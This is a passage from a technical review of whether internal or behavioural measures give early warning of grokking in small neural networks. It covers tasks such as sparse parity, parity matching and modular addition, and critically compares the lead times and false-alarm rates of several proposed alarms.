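It is uncertain whether the correlation would have given a warning. Panigrahi and colleagues were studying how a small student network learns from a larger teacher network's answers, so they did not time the correlation against the movement of the weights. They tried three partly trained teachers, and only the one from the middle of the jump got the student to 100% accuracy. The teacher from the start of the jump did not help, which suggests that its answers contained little information about the relevant bits. But they had sharpened the teachers' probabilities until they were almost yes-or-no labels, which removes the kind of faint preference that an early warning would rely on.

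Their theory is more favorable to behavioral metrics. For a simplified two-stage training procedure, they prove that after the first stage the output's correlation with each relevant bit is at least of order $1/k$. With 324 examples, a correlation of one sixth is three standard errors from zero, though a tester checking 100 bits would want more examples to rule out flukes. If real networks behaved this way, a small test using only the network's outputs would find the relevant bits long before the loss moved.

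Test-set size also matters when the network sees the same examples repeatedly and groks. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks on 1,000 fixed examples with $n = 40$ and $k = 3$. After the jump, 6 or 8 of the 1,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the network's predictions. The number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude at the same time as the held-out loss, so it gave no early warning. The weights of those few neurons began growing rapidly slightly before the jump, but Merrill and colleagues could identify the neurons only from the finished network. Their test set also had only 100 examples. In the toy model, a test that small shows no progress until $a$ is 0.67, so a slight lead over it is weak evidence of early warning.

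When a network learns many parities at once, the total loss hides the separate jumps, as averages over mixed test questions do. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the individual tasks' held-out losses dropped sharply at different times. The weighted total fell more smoothly, with a transition 22.6 times as broad as the median task's.

### Parity with partial credit

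Small changes to the task can make progress visible in the outputs. In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) trained small transformers to read 11 bits and report the parity of the first bit, the first two, and so on up to all 11. A fixed zero at the start brings the number of outputs to 12. The strict score counts an input as correct only if all 12 outputs are right. Ma tested each of 16 runs on all 2,048 possible inputs, so each run's score has no sampling error.

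The strict score first reached 80% between epochs 65 and 337, depending on the run. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) Twenty epochs earlier, an average of 88.6% of individual outputs were already correct, and the correlation-like score that Ma calls truth alignment was 0.74. The strict score was 39% by then, so some of this lead comes from setting the threshold at 80%. But the finer metrics do rise well before the strict score reaches that threshold, and measuring them doesn't require looking inside the network. They probably rise early because the short parities are easy and serve as steps toward the long ones, so partial progress lowers the loss, whereas sparse parity scores only the final product.

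Ma also tracked confidence, the average squared strength of the outputs, which a tester can compute without knowing the right answers. In these runs it rose in step with truth alignment, and twenty epochs before the threshold the two differed by 0.001. Confidence alone would make a bad alarm, though, because networks trained on only 64 examples reached the same confidence while their strict score stayed below 10%.

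### A task where the internal measures are late too

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) make the comparison missing from most of this literature, using a task called parity matching. The network must decide whether two whole numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). Of the 2,304 possible pairs, 267 distinct pairs appear in the training set, which has 304 entries including repeats, and another 1,024 are held out for testing. The runs they analyzed all show grokking, with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs near chance.

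Lin and Wang computed earlier researchers' progress measures on four of these runs and plotted them against held-out loss. The first measure, restricted loss, is the test loss after keeping only the part of the output that follows the correct rule. It stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary held-out loss did. Lin and Wang measured every 25 epochs during the plateau, so this lead is two measurements long. The companion measure, excluded loss, began to rise only around the time of generalization.

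The two measures modeled on Barak's did no better. The network's overall distance from its starting weights leveled off early in training and then hardly changed. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that follows the even-odd rule stayed near zero until the held-out loss moved.

There were only four runs, and the distance measure differs slightly from the one in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Lin and Wang used the combined movement of all the weights, while Barak and colleagues used the largest movement of any single weight. A combined distance can level off while a few important weights keep growing. It is less clear that a few weights would matter on this task, since every input is relevant to some pair. The restricted loss doesn't have this weakness. Lin and Wang built it from the exact rule, so if the rule had been slowly gaining strength in the outputs, the restricted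 loss should have shown it.

On sparse parity, the weights show progress that isn't visible in the loss. On parity matching, the standard internal measures stay flat for nearly as long as the loss does, so a plateau in the loss doesn't by itself mean that these measures can detect hidden progress.

### Short changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang's own method does find something much earlier. At a chosen moment in the plateau, they copied the full state of the run to create a branch. For 500 epochs, they changed the branch's weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They then restored the original weight decay, kept training, and recorded how much earlier or later the branch generalized than the original run. They made ten branches at each moment, five with stronger weight decay and five with weaker. On parity matching, they changed weight decay by between 1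 and 5% of its normal value.

In the run they describe most fully, changing weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time of generalization in no consistent pattern. Starting somewhere between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, the stronger they made weight decay, the earlier the branch generalized. Test accuracy was still at chance then, and the original run took about 4,000 more epochs to reach 90%.

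The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the change, since across 30 runs it stayed on average within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau. Lin and Wang interpret this to mean that early changes can send the network toward a different solution, while later ones only change how fast it reaches a solution already settled. To test this, they measured the test loss along a straight line in weight space from the original run's solution to each branch's. The loss rose to a high barrier for early changes, but the barrier nearly vanished for late ones, even though the ordered effect on timing remained.

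They found similar ordering before generalization in 24 runs of sparse parity and 16 of modular addition. With an $\ell_1$ penalty, a different kind of shrinkage, the ordering became clear only closer to when generalization began.

The 4,000-epoch lead is measured against accuracy, and Lin and Wang give no matching figure for held-out loss. Most of the lead would probably remain if it were measured against loss, because the loss stays on its plateau until near the transition. A bigger problem is that nobody could have used the lead as a warning. To learn whether changes made at epoch 5,500 have ordered effects, a researcher has to train the branches until they generalize, which happens at roughly the same epoch as in the original run. Anyone with enough computing power to run the branches ahead of the original could instead run an unmodified copy ahead and see when it generalizes.

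It also takes a lot of compute. Mapping that one run took 3,310 branches from 331 starting points. Even if each branch had stopped when the original run generalized, this would be well over a thousand times the original run's training. Ten branches from a single moment would take far less, but the result would still be a behavioral metric, like Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning forecasts, because it consists of the times when test accuracy crosses a threshold.

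The false-alarm rate is unknown. Lin and Wang started with 1,000 runs of parity matching, of which 177 ended with test accuracy of at least 95%. Of those 177, 105 also had a long plateau and a quick rise, and Lin and Wang analyzed the first 30. The 823 runs that fell short would have been natural controls, but the method can't score a run whose branches never reach the accuracy threshold. The pulses do show that the state of training changes thousands of epochs before restricted loss or the Barak-style measures move. Some other measurement of a single checkpoint might detect that change, which would make it a usable warning.

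## Modular addition: reading the learned algorithm before the test score moves

Restricted and excluded loss gave almost no warning on parity matching. They were invented for modular addition, where they start to move thousands of epochs before the held-out loss does. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned to add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 113, so that 70 + 50 gives 7.

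The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 hidden units. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Nanda's team trained it on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, with strong weight decay, and tested it on the rest. The network fitted the training pairs early and generalized after around 10,000 epochs.

### The algorithm

The trained network adds by going around a circle. It has a handful of key frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and for each of them it does the following:

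1. The embedding, which turns each input into a list of numbers, converts $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(w_k a)$, $\sin(w_k a)$, $\cos(w_k b)$ and $\sin(w_k b)$. This places each number at an angle on a circle.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these together to get $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. Because a circle wraps around, the remainder comes for free.
3. The output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

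The network then adds up the cosines for all the key frequencies, which in the main run were $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at $k = 14$, but it scores −0.990 at $k = 35$, so its total is well below the right answer's.

The evidence that the network works this way is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in its logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70%.

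### Restricted and excluded loss

Both measures come from that last test. Let $z_c(a,b)$ be the logit for answer $c$ on inputs $a$ and $b$. For each $c$ this is a table of 113 × 113 numbers. Let $P_K$ be a filter that keeps only the part of each table made of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the key frequencies, and let $\bar z$ be the average of each table. Then

$$L_{\text{restricted}} = -\operatorname{avg}\, \log \operatorname{softmax}(\bar z + P_K z)_{a+b}, \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = -\operatorname{avg}_{\text{train}} \log \operatorname{softmax}(z - P_K z)_{a+b},$$

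where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities and the subscript picks out the right answer. Restricted loss measures how well the network would do if it had only the rule. Excluded loss measures how well it would do on its training pairs without the rule, so it rises when the network starts to depend on the rule for answers it had previously memorized.

Nanda and colleagues divide the main run into three phases:

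- Memorization, up to epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fall together. Held-out loss and restricted loss stay high.
- Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and held-out loss stay flat. The total size of the weights shrinks.
- Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000. Held-out loss drops suddenly, restricted loss keeps falling, and the weights shrink faster as weight decay removes what is left of the memorized answers.

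The jump in accuracy therefore comes during cleanup, when the network has already learned the rule.

### The lead over held-out loss

This case is stronger than most in the literature because its figures include the held-out loss, which also changes late. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) examines the saved checkpoints of a run with the same settings and describes the held-out loss as unchanged or slightly worse until about epoch 9,000. The loss then falls below one millionth by about epoch 14,000. In another rerun, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, held-out accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017.

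Replacing accuracy with held-out loss thus shortens the lead by only 600 to 1,000 epochs. Excluded loss starts to rise at about epoch 1,400, so it still leads held-out loss by roughly 7,600 to 8,000 epochs. The lead of restricted loss is harder to measure. Restricted loss starts to fall sometime during circuit formation, but its curve steepens where grokking begins, so an alarm triggered by the steep part would give much less added lead.

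The figure for excluded loss also overstates its value as an early warning. In all five runs with different random seeds, memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. An alarm that goes off as soon as memorization ends therefore gives little information about when the network will generalize, and the training loss already shows when memorization ends. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to predict the timing. The alarms proposed in 2026 are meant to do so.

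Excluded loss might add a way to predict whether a network will generalize at all. When Nanda's team trained without weight decay, the network memorized its training pairs and never grokked, and excluded loss did not rise. The training loss alone would not have distinguished that run from the successful ones. But they show only one such run, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. They also had networks that had not generalized after 40,000 epochs of training on 10% or 20% of the pairs, and these would make good controls.

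### Why held-out loss stays high

A network that has memorized its training pairs tends to give confident wrong answers to pairs it has never seen, and these can outweigh a correct component that is growing inside the network.

As a toy calculation, suppose that on every held-out pair memorization adds 15 to the logit of one random wrong answer, and the rule adds $G$ to the logit of the right answer. The other 111 logits are zero. Guessing evenly among all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

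| Strength of the rule, $G$ | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Loss with the memorized part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.0 | 4.73 |
| 5 | 0% | 10.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0% | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| 14 | 0% | 1.3 | 0.0001 |
| 16 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.00001 |

At $G = 10$, the rule alone would be nearly perfect, but the network gets every answer wrong and its loss is still worse than guessing. Restricted loss is good at detecting this situation.

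The held-out loss in the table is high, but it falls by one unit for every unit that the rule gains. For the real loss to stay flat, the memorized push toward wrong answers would have to grow about as fast as the rule, which is possible even though the weights as a whole were shrinking at the time. Alternatively, the loss may have fallen without the drop being obvious in the plots. Balcells plots it on a logarithmic axis that covers about seven powers of ten, where a fall from 15 to 5 would take up around 7% of the height. The losses at every stage of training are published for both reruns, so this would be easy to check. If they show a steady decline, much of the 8,000-epoch lead could disappear.

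In *Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, Liu (2023) reproduced a smaller network that learns the same kind of task, and found that mean held-out loss rose for a while as held-out accuracy improved. A few very confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements in an average, so a tester waiting for mean loss to fall would have missed the start of the improvement. Liu also suggests that grokking may look less dramatic in squared error, the loss used there, than in accuracy.

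Confident mistakes would affect some simple behavioral metrics much less than they affect held-out loss. One is the rank of the right answer among all 113. In the toy model, the right answer moves to second place as soon as $G$ is above zero. Another is the average of the logits over held-out pairs with the same right answer, about 79 pairs per group. The memorized errors point in different directions, so they mostly cancel. In the toy model, the averaged logits favor the right answer once $G$ passes about 0.8, compared with 15 for a single pair. Real memorization errors may not be this independent, so the gain would probably be smaller. But these metrics require only the outputs and the answer key, and until someone has tried metrics like them, held-out loss is a weak baseline for an internal measure.

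Accuracy can also rise while cross-entropy barely changes, because an answer can be right by a tiny margin. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) prove that a network can get every training pair right while its training loss stays within about 0.02 of the loss from guessing. They also trained 20 small networks on addition modulo 31, using an unusual rule that makes every weight update the same length before weight decay. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window they had fixed in advance, training loss varied by less than 8% while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

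Their internal measure is a replacement readout fitted to the network's hidden activations using only the training pairs. It reached 90% accuracy on the held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. Fixing the window beforehand reduces the usual reliance on hindsight. But the 3,000-update lead is measured against accuracy, and the flat curve is the training loss rather than the held-out loss.

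### Whether restricted loss is an internal measure

A tester who knows the key frequencies can compute restricted loss by applying the filter to the network's output log-probabilities, without access to the logits. The log-probability of an answer is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for all 113 answers to that input pair. The filter treats every answer's table in the same way, so this quantity is still the same for every answer after filtering, and subtracting the same amount from every answer doesn't change the softmax. The restricted loss is therefore exactly the same as the one computed from logits, and the same holds for excluded loss.

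By the definitions used here, both measures are behavioral metrics once the frequencies are known, so their long lead over held-out loss is a lead of one behavioral metric over another. The signal was already in the outputs, mixed with a lot of noise from memorization, and the researchers learned which filter would reveal it by studying the weights. This supports using interpretability to design tests more than it supports monitoring activations.

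Nanda and colleagues read the key frequencies off the weights of the finished network, so nobody could have computed these exact curves during the run. An earlier run could not have supplied the frequencies either, because they differ between seeds. 575-lab found that they can differ even when the seed, settings and data are identical, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. One run ended with four frequencies, and a second run with the same setup ended with those four plus $k = 6$, which the first run had built up until epoch 9,000 and then lost.

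Nanda's team mention a variant of excluded loss that reduces this obstacle. It computes excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest value, and they report broadly similar curves. A tester could run it during training, without a finished network to consult, but would still need to know that the solution will be made of waves, which researchers learned by looking inside the network.

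The filter also lets a little memorization through, because it works on the whole table, including the training pairs. Suppose a network has only memorized its training answers, giving each a logit 18.5 above the alternatives (roughly what a training loss of one in a million requires) and giving all answers equal logits on the other pairs. Its restricted loss with five frequencies would be about 4.25 instead of 4.73, so memorization alone could cause an early dip of half a unit.

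### Measures taken from the weights

Measures that need the weights have a mixed record on this task. The most encouraging result is from 575-lab, which tracked how cleanly the embedding traces a circle at each frequency. One of the four final circles was clean by epoch 4,100, almost 6,000 epochs before accuracy passed 90%. The others became clean at epochs 8,400, 9,600 and 10,300, the last of them after accuracy had passed 90%. The network also builds up frequencies that it later drops, so an alarm that responds to any growing frequency would also go off for some of those.

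Nanda and colleagues tracked how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies. This concentration rose slowly at first and sharply only during cleanup, as the held-out loss fell. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which describes the smaller network that Liu reproduced, a similar measure of periodicity began to grow quickly only after held-out accuracy had reached 100%.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, consider the Fourier measures too complicated and propose a simpler one, the average distance between the embeddings of neighboring numbers:

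$$\text{MED} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=0}^{p-1} \lVert \phi(i+1) - \phi(i) \rVert,$$

where $\phi(i)$ is the embedding of the number $i$ and $p$ is the modulus. They recommend it because it changes almost identically to the held-out loss. That is useful to someone who has no held-out data. As an early warning it has an added lead time of about zero.

### A jump that comes from the definition of accuracy

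The long plateau in held-out loss is specific to cases like modular addition. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, built a model that groks by the usual definition and has no plateau in the loss at all. A "student" learns to copy a "teacher", and both do nothing more than multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. The student counts as right on an example if its squared error is below a cutoff $\epsilon$. With random inputs, accuracy is then an exact function of the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

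$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2\mathcal{L}}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function from statistics. Accuracy reaches about 95% when the loss falls to $\epsilon/4$. Training loss gets there first, because training works directly on it. Late in training the held-out loss is larger than the training loss by a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{held-out}} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^{2}},$$

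where $\lambda$ is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. At $\lambda = 0.9$ the factor is about 380. Both losses are falling smoothly at the same rate, and the held-out one simply has further to go. With the learning rate that Levi's team used, their approximate formula puts the two jumps in accuracy about 56,000 steps apart.

Nothing sudden happens inside the student when accuracy jumps. In the main example, the held-out loss starts at 1 and the accuracy cutoff is 0.001. By the time the loss has fallen to 0.1, accuracy has risen only from 2.5% to 8%. A plot of the loss would have shown steady progress from the beginning.

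In this model, an internal measure could not give an earlier warning than the held-out loss. The natural candidate, the squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's, is proportional to that loss, so it adds no lead time.

Levi and colleagues note that such a direct link between accuracy and loss is peculiar to their model. Their explanation doesn't carry over to the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where the held-out loss itself drops suddenly. But it does show that a late jump in accuracy is not evidence of a hidden reorganization, even when the jump comes tens of thousands of steps after the model fits the training data. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the held-out loss first.

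### The local learning coefficient

The measures above are tied to one task. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is an attempt at a measure that works for any network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how much room there is around the network's current weights. Let $w^*$ be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks as

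$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda(w^*)},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, and the exponent $\lambda(w^*)$ is the LLC. (It has nothing to do with the $\lambda$ in Levi's model.) With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the minimum is an ordinary bowl and the LLC is 1. With a loss of $w_1^2 w_2^4$, there are directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss, and the LLC is 1/4.

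A low LLC means that many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well, so the solution is simpler in the sense that it takes less information to specify. A network that has memorized thousands of separate answers should have a higher LLC than one that has learned a rule.

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by jiggling the weights. They start from the current weights, take many small noisy training steps while a penalty pulls the weights back toward the start, and average the loss along the way:

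$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at } w^*\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. Each sample costs about as much as a training step. The estimate needs no held-out data, and it can differ between networks whose training losses look the same, as Barez and colleagues also note. One complication for early warning is that the definition assumes a local minimum, while a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually isn't at one.

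Most of the evidence on the LLC in modular addition comes from an exchange on the forum LessWrong. Van Wingerden estimated the LLC throughout a grokking run and reported that it closely tracked the held-out loss, even though the estimate uses only training data. Theory gives some reason to expect this, because the LLC determines an idealized Bayesian learner's error on new data, but ordinary training is a different process, so the match was not guaranteed.

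A reader asked how well "unprincipled metrics" would do in the same setup, such as the overall size of the weights or the average log-probability on the training data. The reader also proposed a purely behavioral metric, the model's average log-probability on test inputs, computed without using their labels. Another participant ran the comparison a few times, training on half of the pairs, and thought many different metrics might capture the process in such a simple model. Van Wingerden made a similar plot and concluded that the LLC and the weight norm measure basically the same thing in this setup, though not in every setup.

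That conclusion leaves out the log-probabilities, so the exchange settled only half of the question. A measure that closely tracks the held-out loss changes little or no earlier than the loss does. The LLC is useful on this task because it tracks generalization without held-out examples, but the weight norm does the same with a tiny fraction of the computation.

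## Alarms for grokking proposed in 2026 and what they were scored against

Three alarms proposed in 2026 are meant to warn of grokking in advance. Unlike restricted loss, they don't require knowing what algorithm the network will learn. One uses gradients, one uses activations, and one uses only output probabilities. Their developers timed each alarm against the point when test accuracy reached a threshold of 90% or more.

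### How the alarms work

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, Xu takes a small step on one batch of examples and then a step on another, and compares the result with taking the steps in the opposite order. Where the loss surface has no curvature, both orders lead to the same weights. Where it curves, they lead to different ones. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, scaled by the sizes of the steps:

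$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert},$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the end points, $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients on the two batches, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each reading is a median over several pairs of batches. The alarm fires when a reading exceeds 20 and is also more than ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three readings.

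Xu first tested the alarm on small transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97. In 12 runs that grokked, it fired 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps. The follow-up, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), adds two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of parentheses and outputs the nesting depth at each position. For these tasks, the event is test accuracy of at least 98% at three evaluations in a row. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm fired at step 3,000 and the event came at step 115,000, so the lead was 97% of the steps up to the event.

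The alarm that uses activations comes from Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*. It takes the activations just before the network's last layer on held-out examples and groups them by right answer. It then computes

$$\text{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between the centers of different groups}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own group's center}}.$$

Held-out examples with the same answer are scattered while a network has only memorized its training data, and they cluster once it has learned the rule. The alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold that Golwala chose on one seed and then kept. In eight networks learning multiplication modulo 97, it fired an average of 950 steps before held-out accuracy exceeded 95%, with a standard deviation of 250. These networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900. An alarm based on a fall in the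 total size of the weights fired an average of 450 steps after grokking.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, base their alarm only on the model's outputs. Every two steps, they record the log-probability of the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples and summarize the 100 values by 19 quantiles. For each window of 500 steps, they fit a linear rule for how the quantiles change over time. The residual is the rule's relative error in reconstructing the window, and it rises when the outputs change in a more complicated way than steady drift. The alarm fires when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

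Wang and colleagues scored their alarm against the point at which test accuracy reaches 99%. They tested it on modular addition with held-out seeds, where five runs grokked and 12 did not. The AUROC was about 0.93. The alarm fired before the event in four of the five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also fired in six of the 12 runs that did not grok.

### How much of the lead comes from the accuracy threshold

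Neither Xu nor Golwala plots held-out loss, so we don't know how much lead time their alarms add over it. Both give enough detail about accuracy to show that much of the reported lead depends on where they set the threshold.

In the second paper, Xu times the same six runs both to the first step with 95% accuracy and to sustained accuracy of 98%.

| Task and seed | Alarm | First reaches 95% | Sustains 98% |
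|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

With the looser criterion, the mean lead falls from about 4,730 steps to 800 on Dyck and from about 5,770 to 2,030 on SCAN. Most of the reported lead was therefore the time the network took to get from 95% to a stable 98%. The lead over the best behavioral metric is probably even smaller.

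The bound is much tighter for Golwala's alarm. In a separate early-stopping experiment with the alarm, Golwala measured held-out accuracy 200 steps after it fired in five runs and found 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Guessing would give about 1%, and with about 6,600 held-out pairs, a rise from 1% to 5% is far too large to be noise. An alarm set at 5% accuracy would therefore have fired at most 200 steps after the ILDR alarm in every run, and possibly before it. The ILDR alarm's mean lead over 95% accuracy in these runs was 980 steps, so lowering the accuracy threshold to 5% removes at least 780 steps of that lead, without any finer metric.

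A 5% threshold might also cause false alarms, if accuracy drifts that high in networks that never generalize. But accuracy would have crossed even a 30% threshold within 200 steps of the ILDR alarm in four of the five runs. ILDR also doesn't reduce the data needed, since it requires labeled held-out examples, and the pass through the network used to compute it also gives those examples' log-probabilities. In Golwala's benchmark, one ILDR reading took about 41 times as long as a training step.

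The alarm may add more lead time on harder tasks. It led by 2,900 of 9,100 steps on modular division, and by 14,800 of 20,200 on a task that combines rearrangements of five objects. Each figure comes from a single run, and Golwala doesn't report held-out accuracy just after the alarm for either. The weight-size alarm, which takes much less compute, did nearly as well on the rearrangement task, leading by 12,600 steps. This would be a good run for plotting held-out log-probability.

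When Golwala trained on more of the possible pairs, the alarm no longer came before the event. With 50% of the pairs, both came at step 3,100, and with 40%, the alarm came 500 steps after the event. Golwala's explanation is that with plentiful data, the activations reorganize at about the same time as the network generalizes. That may be right, but the alarm couldn't have fired earlier anyway, because it takes its baseline at step 3,000. By that step, the network trained on 40% of the pairs had already passed 95% accuracy.

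### Testing the power law against an alarm at a fixed step

Xu's case for the commutator defect rests partly on a scaling law. Changing the learning rate changes when the network groks, and across these runs the lead time grows roughly as $t^{\alpha}$, where $t$ is the grokking step. The fitted exponents are 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. All are above 1, so the lead time takes up a larger share of the run when training is slower. Xu concludes that the alarm is most useful when training is slow, and that the law can be used to estimate roughly how long after the alarm the network will grok.

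However, an alarm that carries no information about timing would produce the same pattern. Suppose an alarm always fires at some early step $c$, whatever the network is doing. Its lead is $t - c$, and the slope of the lead against $t$ on logarithmic axes is

$$\frac{d \log (t-c)}{d \log t} = \frac{t}{t-c},$$

which is always greater than 1. The slope is 2 when $t$ is twice $c$, 1.11 when $t$ is ten times $c$, and 1.01 when $t$ is a hundred times $c$. A straight line fitted over a wide range of $t$ will have a slope somewhere in between. The lead as a share of the run is $1 - c/t$, which approaches 100% as training slows.

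Xu's tables of individual runs allow a comparison between the reported alarms and alarms at a fixed step. Moving every SCAN alarm to step 1,000 and refitting the power law to the same 11 runs gives an exponent of 1.21, close to the reported 1.18. The fit is almost as good, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the fit explains) of 0.985 against 0.990. On Dyck, an alarm fixed at step 600 gives an exponent of 1.12, against the reported 1.13. The Dyck exponent also depends heavily on one run, in which the alarm came only 200 steps before the event, and drops to 0.97 without it. Xu reports that an earlier analysis of Dyck with only three learning rates gave 0.91.

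For modular arithmetic, Xu gives averages rather than individual runs. At a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm fired at about step 1,580 and the networks grokked at about step 2,700. At 0.00003, the alarm fired at about step 8,000 and the networks grokked at about step 136,000. On log-log axes, the slope of lead time against grokking time between these two points is 1.21. It would be 1.22 if the alarm always fired at step 1,580.

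A power law with an exponent above 1 also fails for runs that grok late enough, because the predicted lead would put the alarm before the start of training. This already happens in Xu's data. The fitted law gives a lead of about 140,000 steps for the SCAN run that grokked at step 115,000, and about 70,600 steps for the slowest Dyck run, which grokked at step 68,000.

Comparing runs with the same learning rate tests more directly whether the timing of the alarm predicts the timing of grokking. In the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm fired at step 200 each time, while the networks grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu took readings at least 100 steps apart, so step 200 was at most the third reading, and that reading had helped set the alarm's baseline. At 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm (step 1,000) grokked last (step 44,000), and the run with the latest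 alarm (step 13,500) grokked first (step 29,000). In the SCAN runs at 0.0005, alarms between steps 1,000 and 1,500 preceded grokking at steps ranging from 1,800 to 16,000. Three runs per learning rate are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but there is no sign of a strong one.

One possible reason is how the defect is scaled. For small steps, its numerator is proportional to the size of the gradients and its denominator to the square of that size. If the gradients became ten times smaller and the curvature didn't change, the defect would rise tenfold. Gradients shrink as a network memorizes its training data, so the alarm may partly reflect memorization. This is only a conjecture, because curvature also tends to fall as the training loss approaches zero. Plotting the defect against the training loss would test it.

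Golwala's ILDR alarm does better on this test. In the eight multiplication runs, grokking times had a standard deviation of about 470 steps, so the leads of an alarm at a fixed step would have had the same standard deviation. The ILDR alarm's leads had a standard deviation of 250 steps, so the time it fires helps predict when a run will grok. This is not surprising if accuracy is already rising at about the time the alarm fires, as the early-stopping runs suggest.

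Wang and colleagues' alarm has mixed results against one that always fires at a fixed step. Their networks with the standard weight decay grokked at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361. An alarm that always fired at step 2,330 would precede grokking by about 1,070 steps on average, which matches the median lead of their alarm, and its lead would vary less. But it would also fire in every run that never groks, whereas theirs fired in half of those runs.

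### Runs that never grok

Ten times the baseline is a low threshold for the commutator defect. Two of the operations that Xu tried, $a^2 + ab + b^2$ and $a^3 + ab$, never grokked, but their defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its baseline. The alarm also requires a reading above 20, which a thirtyfold rise would satisfy if the baseline was above about 0.67. Xu doesn't report how many of these runs set off the alarm, but concludes that it cannot be used to tell which operations will generalize. The defect grew by a comparable amount when the four operations that normally grok were trained without weight decay and failed to generalize. The false-alarm rate is therefore probably high. However, some of the networks that "never grokked" reached up to 78% test accuracy, so part of the rise may reflect real but incomplete learning.

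A higher threshold might fix this. Every run that grokked eventually reached at least 513 times its baseline, and no run of the two failing operations exceeded 47 times, so a threshold of 100 times would separate them perfectly. But the alarm would fire later, and Xu notes that the two groups overlap early in training, before any network has grokked. Xu doesn't report how much lead would remain, though it could be calculated from the saved readings. The present threshold already misses some runs. Of the 72 runs in the learning-rate sweep on operations that grok, the scaling law uses only the 43 in which Xu could detect an onset.

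The second paper reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay. But Xu counted how many controls grokked, which was none, instead of how many set off the alarm, so this is not a false-alarm rate. Golwala gives no false-alarm rate either, because every network that trained without interference eventually grokked.

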